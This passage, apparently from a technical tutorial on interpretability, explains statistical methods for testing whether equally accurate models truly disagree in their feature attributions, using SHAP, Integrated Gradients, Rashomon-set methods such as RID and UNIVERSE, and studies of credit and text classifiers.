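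For some of the networks, the distances may not be due to the background data alone. SHAP attributions and the average background prediction should add up to the model's output, but for these networks the sums differed between the sampled-background runs and the full-data run, by up to 0.216 on Give Me Some Credit. The sums for the tree models agreed almost exactly, which makes the decision-tree result the most reliable. Checking these sums takes a few lines of code and can catch runs that are not explaining the same prediction.

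### Explainers that make no random draws

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are deterministic, so their noise floor is zero apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. To find out whether a difference depends on an arbitrary choice someone made, the analyst has to vary that choice.

**Integration steps.** Müller and colleagues measured how much Integrated Gradients attributions changed as the number of steps increased. For networks trained on a breast cancer dataset, the average change was 0.003 from 25 to 50 steps and 0.0006 from 100 to 125. For networks trained on news texts, it was still 0.033 from 150 to 300 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.138, so some explanations changed far more than others. If doubling the number of steps changes the attributions by a sizeable fraction of the difference between two models, there are too few steps. The attributions should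 also add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, which provides a second check.

Integrated Gradients explains a prediction relative to a baseline input, so changing the baseline changes what is being explained, as changing the background does in SHAP. The analyst can explain every model under each of several reasonable baselines, such as all zeros and the average person, in a crossed design. Because the baselines are chosen deliberately and not drawn at random, the analyst should report the results for each one separately. If two models differ in the same way under every baseline, the conclusion does not depend on the choice among them. If they differ only when the baseline is all zeros, the cause may be how the models treat an input unlike any real person.

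The analyst can alter the input by less than its measurement error and explain the altered versions. For example, an income can be moved within the range that rounds to the same hundred dollars. Every model should receive the same altered versions, and the analyst should keep only those that barely change the prediction. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) does this for a whole Rashomon set. It shifts the inputs slightly, explains every model again with SHAP and LIME, and checks whether the attributions change as expected.

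Variation under tiny input changes can come from the model as well as from explainer noise. The gradient of many neural networks jumps when the input crosses certain boundaries, and an explainer that shows the jump is describing the network correctly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* cautions that an unexpected change does not necessarily mean that the explainer has failed. The cause matters less when comparing models, though. If a 20-dollar change in an applicant's income shifts one model's attribution as much as switching to the other model does, the difference between the two models at that exact income is weak evidence of how they treat similar applicants.

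## Testing whether disagreement would survive more data and more models

A pool of models trained on one dataset with different seeds shows how much explanations vary when retraining on that dataset, but not how much they would vary with another sample from the same population. Regularised logistic regression is an extreme case, since 100 training seeds produce 100 identical attributions. A new sample of applicants would still change the weights, but we can't estimate by how much from the pool.

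### Varying the data as well as the seed

In a *nested design*, the analyst draws several training samples and trains several models on each, with new seeds every time. The attribution from seed s on sample d is then

φ(d, s) = μ + δ(d) + η(d, s)

where μ is the overall average, δ(d) is the shift shared by all models trained on sample d, and η(d, s) is what the seed adds. Let V_data and V_seed be the variances of δ and η, each summed over the features. Two models trained on the same sample have an expected squared distance of 2V_seed, and two models trained on different samples have one of 2(V_data + V_seed).

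Suppose the two averages are 0.020 and 0.050. Then V_seed is 0.020/2 = 0.010 and V_data is (0.050 − 0.020)/2 = 0.015, so 60% of the disagreement comes from the data. Reseeding on a single dataset would have given only the 0.020 average. Any remaining explainer noise adds equally to both averages, so it inflates V_seed and leaves V_data unchanged.

Most of the effort should go into drawing more samples. The table shows five ways to allocate 60 training runs when V_data and V_seed are equal, all the variance belongs to one feature, and the effects are normally distributed.

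| Training samples | Seeds per sample | Standard error of V_data, as a share of V_data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 105% |
| 6 | 10 | 70% |
| 12 | 5 | 51% |
| 20 | 3 | 44% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) applies a similar design to the performance of software agents trained by reinforcement learning, using three independent draws of data and eight training seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance on every task, while the data draw accounted for 48% on the hardest task. The 48% figure is rough because there were only three draws, but it shows that a study that varied only the seed could have missed much of the variance.

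Individual networks can't be matched up after retraining, so the analyst can only check whether the amount of spread recurs or whether two kinds of model, such as linear models and random forests, still differ in the same way. To check for a difference between kinds, the analyst trains both on every sample and sees whether the difference between their average attributions keeps the same sign.

### Drawing the samples

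The training samples should overlap as little as possible. If an attribution behaves like an average over the training cases, and two equally large training sets share a fraction q of their cases, the squared distance between their attributions is only 1 − q times what independent sets would give. In ten-fold cross-validation, each training set leaves out a different tenth of the data, so any two share eight ninths of their cases. The squared distance between their attributions is therefore about a ninth of what independent sets would give.

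*Teach it to stop, not just to click* reports that performance had a standard deviation of 0.18 across runs on subsamples of one batch of data and 0.36 across runs on independent batches. Three of ten runs on independent batches failed badly, but none of the 24 runs on subsamples did.

Overlap between training sets also weakens a finding in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals. The study used networks' gradients to select features, under 20 seeds and 13 training sets that each left out one sample. The selected features were more alike across training sets with the same initial weights than across seeds, and the study concludes that the initial weights mainly determined the ranking. The seeds clearly affected the selection, but any two training sets shared 11 of their 12 samples, so the comparison was a weak test of the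 data's effect.

An analyst with plenty of data can divide it into separate blocks. Otherwise the usual method is the *bootstrap*, which draws n cases with replacement from the n available. For estimates that behave like averages, bootstrap samples vary about as much as fresh samples of size n would. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Because some cases are repeated, the analyst has to keep all copies of a case on the same side of any split between training and validation. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) adds that resampling degrades each model, whereas a Rashomon set built from the full data contains only good models. Some disagreement between bootstrapped models may therefore come from the information lost in resampling.

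### What more data can settle when features are correlated

A regression with two correlated features shows which disagreements more data would remove. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the outcome includes random noise with variance s². With n training cases, each weight estimated by least squares has variance s²/(n(1 − r²)), and the covariance between the two estimates is −r s²/(n(1 − r²)). The variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances minus twice the covariance:

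Var(w1 − w2) = 2s²(1 + r) / (n(1 − r²)) = 2s² / (n(1 − r))

The same steps give a variance of 2s²/(n(1 + r)) for the sum of the weights. At r = 0.95, the variance of the difference is 39 times that of the sum. The data therefore determine the features' joint effect quite well but give little information about how to divide it between them.

The table takes s = 1 and r = 0.95. Its last column assumes true weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

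| Training cases | Standard deviation of w1 − w2 | Chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.045 | 1.3% |

If the true weights are exactly equal, the order of their estimates stays random however large the sample, even as the difference between the estimates shrinks towards zero. More data would then reduce Euclidean distance but not improve rank agreement.

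Now suppose the analyst has unlimited data and knows the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), but accepts any model whose mean squared error is at most 0.01 above the minimum. The minimum is 1, all of it from noise, so the tolerance is 1%. Moving an amount t from the second weight to the first changes each prediction by t(x1 − x2), and the mean square of this change is 2t²(1 − r), or 0.1t² here. t can therefore be as large as 0.316 in either direction, so weights from about (0.82, 0.18) to (0.18, 0.82) qualify. For a person two standard deviations above the mean on both features, the SHAP attributions could be (1.63, 0.37) or (0.37, 1.63).

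More data of the same kind will never narrow that range. The tolerance allows the weights to differ by at most √(2ε/(1 − r)), which is 0.63 here. The standard deviation from sampling is √(2s²/(n(1 − r))). Whatever the correlation, the two are equal when n = s²/ε, which is 100 cases in this example. With 20,000 cases, the largest allowed difference is 14 times the standard deviation from sampling.

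Different data could help, though. If the analyst collects cases where the two features don't rise and fall together, so that r falls to 0.5, the largest allowed difference drops from 0.63 to 0.2.

Whether a pool of trained models reflects this freedom depends on how they were trained. Least squares always returns the best weights for its data, so least-squares fits differ only because of sampling noise. Searching the model class shows all of the freedom. In a synthetic example with a correlation of 0.9, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) searched for 1,000 good sparse models, and feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, which had a similar importance score.

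### Plotting disagreement against the amount of data

The two parts behave differently as the training set grows, so a plot can separate them. Sampling variance halves each time the number of cases doubles, and the rest levels off:

V(n) = a + b/n

where V(n) is the average squared distance between models trained on different samples of size n. If V is 0.050 at 500 cases and 0.030 at 1,000, then b = 20 and a = 0.010. The formula predicts 0.015 at 4,000 cases. Two sizes always fit the formula exactly, so the analyst needs at least one more to check it. The procedure is:

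1. Choose training sizes that double, stopping where separate samples run out.
2. At each size, train several seeds on several samples, tuning the settings again each time.
3. Select models with the same tolerance and the same held-out cases at every size.
4. Subtract the noise floor, then plot the distances within and between samples.

The number of models in the Rashomon set cannot replace a distance between their explanations. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows mathematically that the number of ways to label N records within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with N. The set can therefore get much larger as records are added, even while its explanations become more alike.

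*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on five tabular datasets. They compared 17 types of model, none of them a neural network, and kept the three best for each dataset. They trained each on 16 cases, 32 cases and so on up to the full training set, with ten-fold cross-validation at every size, and computed SHAP attributions on a fixed test set. They measured how well a model's explanations agreed between folds, and how well each model's explanations agreed with a "consensus", the average explanation at the largest training size. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each kind of agreement with training size. The p-values are corrected for testing five datasets.

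| Dataset | Cases | Agreement between folds | p | Agreement with consensus | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 0.89 | < 0.001 | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Framingham | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.075 | 0.88 | < 0.001 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.061 | 0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.65 |

Poiret and colleagues conclude that explanations converge as data grow, and that those based on fewer than 128 cases are too variable to rely on. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. For agreement between folds, only the COMPAS result is significant after the correction. The results for agreement with the consensus look stronger, but the consensus comes from the models trained on the most data, so those models are bound to resemble it. Each larger training set also contained all the smaller ones, which the p-values don't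 account for. The 128-case threshold comes from datasets with 7 to 30 features and probably doesn't apply to datasets with more features.

Two of the datasets show why accuracy should be plotted alongside agreement. On German Credit, none of the models predicted much better than chance, so there was little signal for their explanations to converge on. On Diabetes, models trained on very few cases agreed closely but predicted poorly. Agreement fell as the training set grew, then rose again. An analyst who looked only at the smallest training size would have concluded that the explanations were stable.

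The explanation that models agree on can also change as disagreement falls with more data. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) splits the error in a feature's importance into the spread among models trained on equally small samples and the distance between their average and that of models trained on 200 examples. With 30 examples, the distance was about a third of the spread, so averaging over models trained on these small samples would have come fairly close to the 200-example result.

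### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Varying the data matters even for an analyst who can list every good model. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* shows this with 500 bootstrap resamples of a simulated dataset of 124 cases. Across these resamples, the number of decision trees in the Rashomon set ranged from ten to over 10,000. On one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them did not need it. On another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which makes the feature look essential.

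The method, RID for short, combines the resamples into one distribution:

RID_j(k) = average over bootstrap samples of (share of models in that sample's Rashomon set for which feature j has importance of at most k)

The analyst draws a bootstrap sample, finds its whole Rashomon set, computes the importance of feature j in every model, and records the share of models where it is at or below k. The average of these shares over many samples is the estimate of RID_j(k). Each sample counts equally, however many models it yields. For example, if three samples have sets of 10, 1,000 and 100 models, and feature j has no positive importance in 50%, 10% and 30% of the models, respectively, the estimate of RID_j(0) is 30%. Pooling all 1,110 models would give 12%, because the largest set would dominate.

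One guarantee covers the number of bootstrap samples, B. For a given feature and value of k, the estimate is within t of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The formula requires 738 samples for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The paper's example uses 471 samples for an error of 0.075 and states 90% confidence, but by this formula the confidence is 99%. The limit is the value that infinitely many resamples of the *same* dataset would give, so more resampling will not help if that dataset is unrepresentative.

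A second theorem connects RID to the process that generated the data, but only under the strong assumption that models whose losses are distributed like those of the true process also have similar importances. The duplicated income column violates this assumption, because a model that uses only the copy has exactly the same loss as the true model on every dataset, but the importances of the two columns are swapped. With r = 0.95 the assumption can hold, but a small difference in loss still allows a large difference in importance. The theorem also requires the losses of models in the set to approach those of the true process, which a fixed tolerance may prevent.

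In simulations with a known true process, RID and four of the simpler methods separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. A harder test built an interval for each feature's importance from one training set and checked it against the true process on 500 new datasets. RID's intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time, while every other method almost always missed it for at least one feature. Across 50 independent datasets from each noisy process, the intervals had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for two methods that use the Rashomon set of a single dataset. Neither score penalises wide intervals, so part of RID's advantage may come from width.

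The study then applied RID to 14,614 HIV-infected cells to find genes that predict how much viral RNA a cell contains. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with positive importance in 78.4% of the distribution. The paper describes this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. However, in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, the range of importance across the Rashomon set included zero, so almost every sample allowed a good tree that did not rely on it. The 78.4% is a share of trees, so near-duplicate trees can inflate it. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling cells shows only how the results might vary with other cells from those two people. A claim about patients in general would require resampling donors.

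### Newer versions

Finding a Rashomon set hundreds of times is slow, but newer algorithms reduce the work. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) computed RID with a faster, approximate tree search, and the importances of the top 20 features correlated almost perfectly with the original ones. A small part of each Rashomon set may also be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features over 20 bootstrap samples, using the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a bank dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a Kendall correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees. The ranking from 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64 and the same top five features as the ranking from 10,000.

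Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, drop the share of models and return to the lowest and highest importance across the set. Their method, UNIVERSE, first widens the limit on loss so that the estimated set is likely to contain every model that would qualify with unlimited data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the added amount is

√( ln(C/δ) / (2n) )

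where C is an upper limit on the number of qualifying models and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With C = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this is 7.6 percentage points at 1,000 cases and 0.8 points at 100,000. The analyst also adds the largest penalty for complexity that the search algorithm uses. Most of this allowance shrinks with more data, while the tolerance itself stays, as in the regression example.

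UNIVERSE then extends the interval at both ends to allow for error in measuring a feature's importance to each model, and again for the effect of unrecorded features. Donnelly and colleagues tested it on altered versions of four real datasets, with samples of 100 to 500,000 cases. Without the wider limit, the estimated sets at every sample size left out models they should have contained. With all the adjustments, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. The tests used the true size of the unrecorded features' effect, which a real analyst would have to guess.

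Their credit example shows how much the tolerance can matter. In the FICO data, the best tree is 71% accurate, and every near-optimal tree relies on a risk score that lenders buy from outside agencies. Once the tolerance is loose enough to admit trees with 68% accuracy, the lower end of the interval for the score's importance reaches zero, so good prediction might be possible without it. Whether lenders need the score depends on whether they would accept a three-point drop in accuracy.

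### Confidence intervals from a few models

Ten models give 45 pairs, but not 45 independent measurements. If one network has an odd explanation, all nine of its pairs show a large distance. With m models, each pair shares a model with 2(m − 2) others. If the distances of two pairs that share a model have correlation c, the variance of the average distance is

(v / number of pairs) × (1 + 2(m − 2)c)

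where v is the variance of a single distance and c can be at most 0.5. Suppose the average distance among ten models is 0.30, the standard deviation across pairs is 0.12 and c is 0.25. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.018, but the correct value is 0.040. Two standard errors either way then give an interval from 0.22 to 0.38 instead of 0.26 to 0.34.

Treating pairs of models as independent can make a difference appear real when it could be noise. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained each type of model with 20 seeds, which gives 190 pairs per type. The average Jaccard similarity of the top five features was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a simple neural network, with standard deviations across pairs of 0.17, 0.13 and 0.19. If the pairs were independent, the gap between boosted trees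 and random forests would be 2.6 standard errors. If the similarities of pairs that share a model have a correlation of c = 0.25, the gap is only 0.8 standard errors. The neural network's explanations are less stable than those of the other two types under either assumption.

Nobody needs to know c to get an interval, because resampling whole models accounts for it:

1. Draw m models with replacement from the m in the pool.
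2. List all pairs of draws, leaving out any pair in which both draws are the same model.
3. Average the distances of the remaining pairs.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

Step 2 is necessary because a model's distance from itself is zero. With m models, two draws pick the same one with probability 1/m, so keeping those pairs would lower the average distance by 10% for ten models. Even without those pairs, an interval from so few models is approximate at best.

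In a nested design, where several models are trained on each training sample, the analyst resamples the training samples, keeping each one's models together, and leaves out pairs that compare a model with itself. Fifty models trained on five samples reflect only five independent draws of the data, so resampling the models individually would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Refits on overlapping training sets need a further correction when the analyst wants an interval for a feature's average importance. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) uses one due to Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the usual variance of the average, v/k for k refits, with

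v × (1/k + test cases / training cases)

where v is now the variance between refits. For ten refits that each train on 80% of the data and test on the rest, the interval becomes 1.9 times as wide. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, shows uncorrected intervals that are very narrow beside the corrected ones, and cautions that even the corrected ones do not have exactly the stated coverage.

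Some differences between kinds of model are large enough to survive any such correction. In the FICO comparison by Rudin and colleagues, the logistic regression and the additive model differed by 23% in their reliance on revolving credit, with a standard error of 2 points across five splits of the data. Even if the correction doubled the standard error, the gap would still be more than five times as large.

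### Testing many features

An analyst who compares two kinds of model on 100 features, testing each at the 5% level, should expect about five false positives if the models do not differ. Testing every pair of features adds many more tests, and even 30 features form 435 pairs, which would give about 22 false positives.

Poiret and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, then divides the result by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. For agreement between folds on Diabetes, the correction raised the p-value, the second smallest of five, from 0.025 to about 0.06. On Framingham, it raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.075.

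Attributions to different features are usually related, because they have to add up to the prediction. To allow for this, the analyst shuffles the labels of the two kinds of model, randomly swapping or keeping them within each training sample and applying the same choice to all features. After each shuffle, the analyst records the largest standardised difference for any feature. A difference under the original labels counts if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. As with explainer seeds, the test needs at least six training samples.

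Even when a difference is statistically significant, the next retrained model may reverse it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, prove that if good models rank two features in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. They recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models, and calling a pair of features unstable if the average difference in their importance is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the average difference is 0.4 times its standard deviation across models. With 25 models, that is 2 standard errors, so the pair passes as stable. But if the differences are normally distributed, a single retrained model would still reverse the order 34% of the time. A company that deploys one model at a time should report this chance of reversal.

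## Checking whether models with different attributions behave differently

Two models' attributions can differ under every explainer seed even though the models compute the same function. This can happen when an explainer uses a network's internal computations, because two networks can reach the same answer by different steps. Suppose network A adds its two inputs directly, giving x1 + x2. Network B first computes h1 = 2x1 + x2 and h2 = x1, then outputs h1 − h2, which also equals x1 + x2. Some versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation pass credit back only through positive contributions. For the input (1, 1), both networks output 2, and in network A each feature gets a credit of 1. In network B all the credit goes to h1, which received 2 from feature 1 and 1 from feature 2, so the features get 1.33 and 0.67. Rerunning the explainer gives the same credits, even though the two networks'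 outputs match on every input.

Researchers call an explainer *implementation invariant* if it gives identical explanations to models with identical outputs. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) note in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* that some authors object to requiring this property, because two different algorithms can reach the same solution and an explanation might properly describe the algorithm. But an auditor who wants to know how applicants will fare needs to know about the models' outputs.

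The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are implementation invariant, and so is SHAP if every model gets the same background examples and the same combinations of features. If one of these explainers gives two models different attributions, the models' outputs must differ on some input. One version of TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for trees, is an exception because it weights each branch by the number of training cases that passed through it. Apicella and colleagues treat lower top-k overlap as stronger evidence that networks decide on different grounds. They measured overlap with both Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Differences in the networks' internal steps alone cannot lower the overlap under Integrated Gradients.

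However, the input on which the models differ may never occur. The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) predict 1 and 0 on the input (1, 0), but they agree whenever the two income columns match. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that if swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then feeding those features to any good model in swapped order gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged.

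The policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* behaved identically until conditions changed, then diverged. The paper proposes using this divergence as an objective way to judge explanations. It leaves for future work which attribution differences go with which changes in conditions, so its result shows that the policies differed, but not that their attributions could have been used to predict how.

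### Measuring each model's response

A behavioural test checks whether attributions predict what happens when someone changes the disputed feature. For model m, input x and a set S of features, define the response as

drop(m, S) = f_m(x) − average of f_m(x with the features in S replaced by background values)

The test then has five steps:

1. Choose inputs for which both models predict the same class. For each one, find the feature with the largest gap between the two attributions, after averaging over explainer seeds so that noise doesn't decide which feature it is.
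2. Replace that feature with the same background values in both models, and record each model's drop.
3. Count how often the model with the larger attribution also has the larger drop. If the attributions carry no information about this, the figure should be about 50%.
4. Correlate the gap in attribution with the gap in drop across inputs, to see whether larger disagreements go with larger differences in behaviour.
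5. Repeat the test on features to which both models give similar attributions. If the responses differ just as much there, the attributions do not show where the models differ.

Linear models pass this test automatically when the explainer is SHAP, because the drop for a feature equals its SHAP attribution. Other models can fail, but some agreement is guaranteed because SHAP computes its attributions from the same kind of response. A harder test uses changes that the explainer did not evaluate, such as cutting an applicant's debt by a fifth or using applicants from a different year.

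Similar attributions do not guarantee similar behaviour either. The table shows three models at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the only background example.

| Model | Output | SHAP attributions | Drop when feature 1 becomes 0 | Drop when both become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Larger of x1 and x2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

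The attributions are identical because SHAP averages over the order in which features enter. The product needs both features and the maximum needs only one, so removing feature 1 affects them very differently. An analyst should therefore remove features one at a time and in groups.

The sum of the attributions in S predicts the drop, and the average squared error of this prediction is a form of *infidelity*, a common check on explanation quality. When infidelity is lower, a difference in attributions is better evidence of a difference in behaviour. Suppose two models attribute 0.40 and 0.10 to debt, and each attribution predicts its own model's drop to within 0.05. The drops must then differ by between 0.20 and 0.40. If the errors can be as large as 0.20, the drops might not differ at all.

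In an early study, *Agree to Disagree* (2021), Watson, Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained networks with identical architectures on chest X-rays, varying only details such as the seed, data order and dropout. By their measure, the explanations were only about 33% consistent on average. They also checked the explanations' quality using infidelity and *sensitivity*, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. These checks help separate disagreement between networks from poor explanations of each network. But infidelity is an average over many changes to the input, so it can be low even when the error for the disputed feature is large. The analyst still needs to measure each network's response to that feature directly.

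### Breaking or preserving correlations

Replacing one feature while holding the others fixed can create inputs that never occur, such as an applicant whose two income columns disagree. A model's output on such inputs depends on how it extrapolates, so two models may differ widely on them without treating any real applicant differently.

The test can instead preserve correlations, by changing related features together or drawing replacement values only from people who match the applicant on everything else. However, if two models give the same output for every input that can occur, a test that uses only those inputs cannot distinguish weights of (1, 0) from weights of (0, 1).

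When features are imperfectly correlated, the choice is a matter of degree. The regression example in the previous section had two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation was 0.95. The tolerance allowed weights of (0.82, 0.18) or (0.18, 0.82).

| Change to the input | Output change, weights (0.82, 0.18) | Output change, weights (0.18, 0.82) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 rises by 1, feature 2 stays fixed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
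| Feature 1 rises by 0.31, feature 2 stays fixed | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Feature 1 rises by 1, feature 2 rises by 0.95 as usual | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

If both features are normally distributed, feature 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.31 among people with the same value of feature 2. A rise of 1 in feature 1 with feature 2 held fixed is 3.2 standard deviations, and only about one person in 700 is that far from the average in either direction. A rise of 0.31 is ordinary, so the gap of 0.20 is a fair estimate of how differently the two models could treat realistic applicants.

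An auditor who worries that one column might stop updating should test the models with the correlation between the features broken, because the failure would break it too. An auditor who wants to know how a replacement model would treat next month's applicants should keep the correlation intact. Reporting both results is better than choosing one, since a large gap between the models in the first test and a small one in the second means that they differ mainly on unusual inputs. Real cases in which the features don't follow their usual correlation are more convincing than artificial ones, if the data contain enough of them.

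Deleting a feature and retraining shows whether the data allow a good model without that feature, but not whether the existing model uses it.

### Equal predictions with different slopes

Two models can also differ on perfectly realistic inputs near the one being explained. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 30, in thousands of dollars, and the average debt is 20. Near this applicant, the models estimate the risk of default as

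model A: 0.60 + 0.010 × (debt − 30)

model B: 0.60 − 0.002 × (debt − 30)

Models A and B both give an applicant a risk of 0.60. SHAP attributes +0.10 to debt in model A and −0.02 in model B. If the lender accepts anyone with a risk below 0.55, paying off 6,000 dollars of debt would get the applicant accepted under model A but would slightly raise the risk under model B. Comparing only the two predictions would not reveal this difference, because an attribution depends on the shape of the function around a point as well as its value there.

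Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, illustrate the effect with 200 small networks trained on synthetic data with two features. The networks differed only in their training seeds. They kept the best 3%, with validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%, and compared the gradients across the input space. At one point where the networks' predictions agreed closely, their gradients pointed in very different directions. Even when both predictions and gradients agree, models can differ in how far an input must move to change the decision, so advice on how to get accepted under one model may fail under another.

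A difference in slope does not always matter, because two models' gradients can disagree strongly while their outputs hardly differ anywhere. Suppose one model has a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.1 units, and the other does not. The ripple has a slope of up to 0.63 but never moves the output by more than 0.01. The analyst should therefore test changes large enough to matter to an applicant, such as the 6,000 dollars above.

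Brunet and colleagues then compared SHAP-style explanations for 1,000 people in each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk. For each dataset they trained 1,224 models (408 combinations of model type and settings, with three seeds each) and kept the best 36. They also trained the best combination 100 times with different seeds. The table gives the probability that explanations of a person's prediction differ between two models from the same group. The top three features count as different if either the features or their signs differ.

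| Models compared | Difference | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, same settings | Top three differ | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| 100 seeds, same settings | A top-three feature reverses sign | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Best 36, varied settings | Top three differ | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Best 36, varied settings | A top-three feature reverses sign | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

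New seeds often changed the top three but rarely produced a contradiction like the one between models A and B. Contradictions were much more common among the best 36 models. These differed in type and settings, and the seed also determined which cases each one trained on, so the table does not show which of these factors caused the contradictions.

For linear models with independent features, Brunet and colleagues derive when a contradiction is possible. If the best weight for a feature is smaller in size than

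√( ε / (v + α) )

then some model within the tolerance ε gives the feature the opposite sign. Here v is the feature's mean square and α is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With v = 1, no penalty and a tolerance of 0.01, this applies to any weight below 0.1. Positive correlation between features widens the range.

The team used the same explainer samples for every model, so identical functions would receive identical explanations. Any difference between explanations therefore proves that the models' outputs differ on at least one sampled input. However, most of those inputs mix one person's values with another's, and some may be unrealistic. The percentages also still include some explainer noise, because the effect of using a particular sample varies between models. The choice of background matters too, because it determines what each person is compared with. Using a single average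 applicant instead of 100 sampled ones raised the figures in the first row to 72%, 54% and 48%.

The spread of the models' risk predictions for a person was a poor guide to how much their explanations disagreed. On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver, the rank correlation between the spread of predictions and the agreement of explanations was between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so predictions that varied more across models tended to have less stable explanations. An auditor cannot assume that a prediction has a stable explanation because all the models agree on it.

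### Text classifiers and the word "John"

In text, the disputed features are words, which are easy to change. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news from opinion in articles from a Belgian public broadcaster's website. They fine-tuned it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights of the new output layers, the order of the articles and the dropout. Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

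The researchers then selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, which were within 0.7 percentage points of each other and did not differ significantly. For two short texts that these models all classified as news, they computed word scores with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and correlated the scores from half of the models with those from the other half. The correlation averaged 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. Unrelated scores would give 0. Using all 200 models gave 0.15 and 0.39, so selecting for similar accuracy made almost no difference. Two texts are too few to estimate a typical correlation.

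The explanations also differed in a way readers would notice. For one news article, the explanations for models trained from two different seeds put most of the weight on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. The explanation for a third model put it on nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". If these explanations describe how the models behave, replacing the political nouns with neutral ones should lower the third model's confidence more than the others', and removing the punctuation should lower the others' confidence more than the third's.

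Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether the variation comes from the models or from unfaithful explanations. One of their hypotheses is that scores for single words are too simple to explain a model that uses many kinds of feature at once. A second set of 1,000 articles, from the newspaper *Le Soir*, could provide some evidence. The best accuracy on this set was 90.5%, so the models made more errors and could disagree more often. If pairs of models with dissimilar explanations also disagreed more often in their predictions on these articles, the explanations would reflect something about the models' behaviour.

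The comparison model was a logistic regression trained on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. It reached 88.9% accuracy and always converged on the same solution, so its explanation never changed. That stability comes from the training method and is not evidence that the explanation is more faithful. Its word-level explanations omit two of the features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, because these describe the whole article.

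In March 2026, Loncour and colleagues tested the explanations on tasks where they knew the right answer. They created 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed in a single word, which was "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, an English language model, and kept 100, all with 100% test accuracy. Across 80 texts, the explanations were almost identical from seed to seed, and only the name received a high score. When the researchers shuffled the words in every sentence, stability fell slightly but significantly for all but one text.

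They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the classes differed only in whether "John" was present. Explanations for sentences with "John" were still very stable, but for sentences without it, stability fell to about 0.7 on the mean-correlation measure. The true reason for the prediction in those sentences is that "John" is missing, but Layer-wise Relevance Propagation can only score words that are in the text. It therefore assigns the scores to words that do not matter, and does so differently for different models. The scores weren't entirely random, since the first and last words and those near the replaced word tended to score higher.

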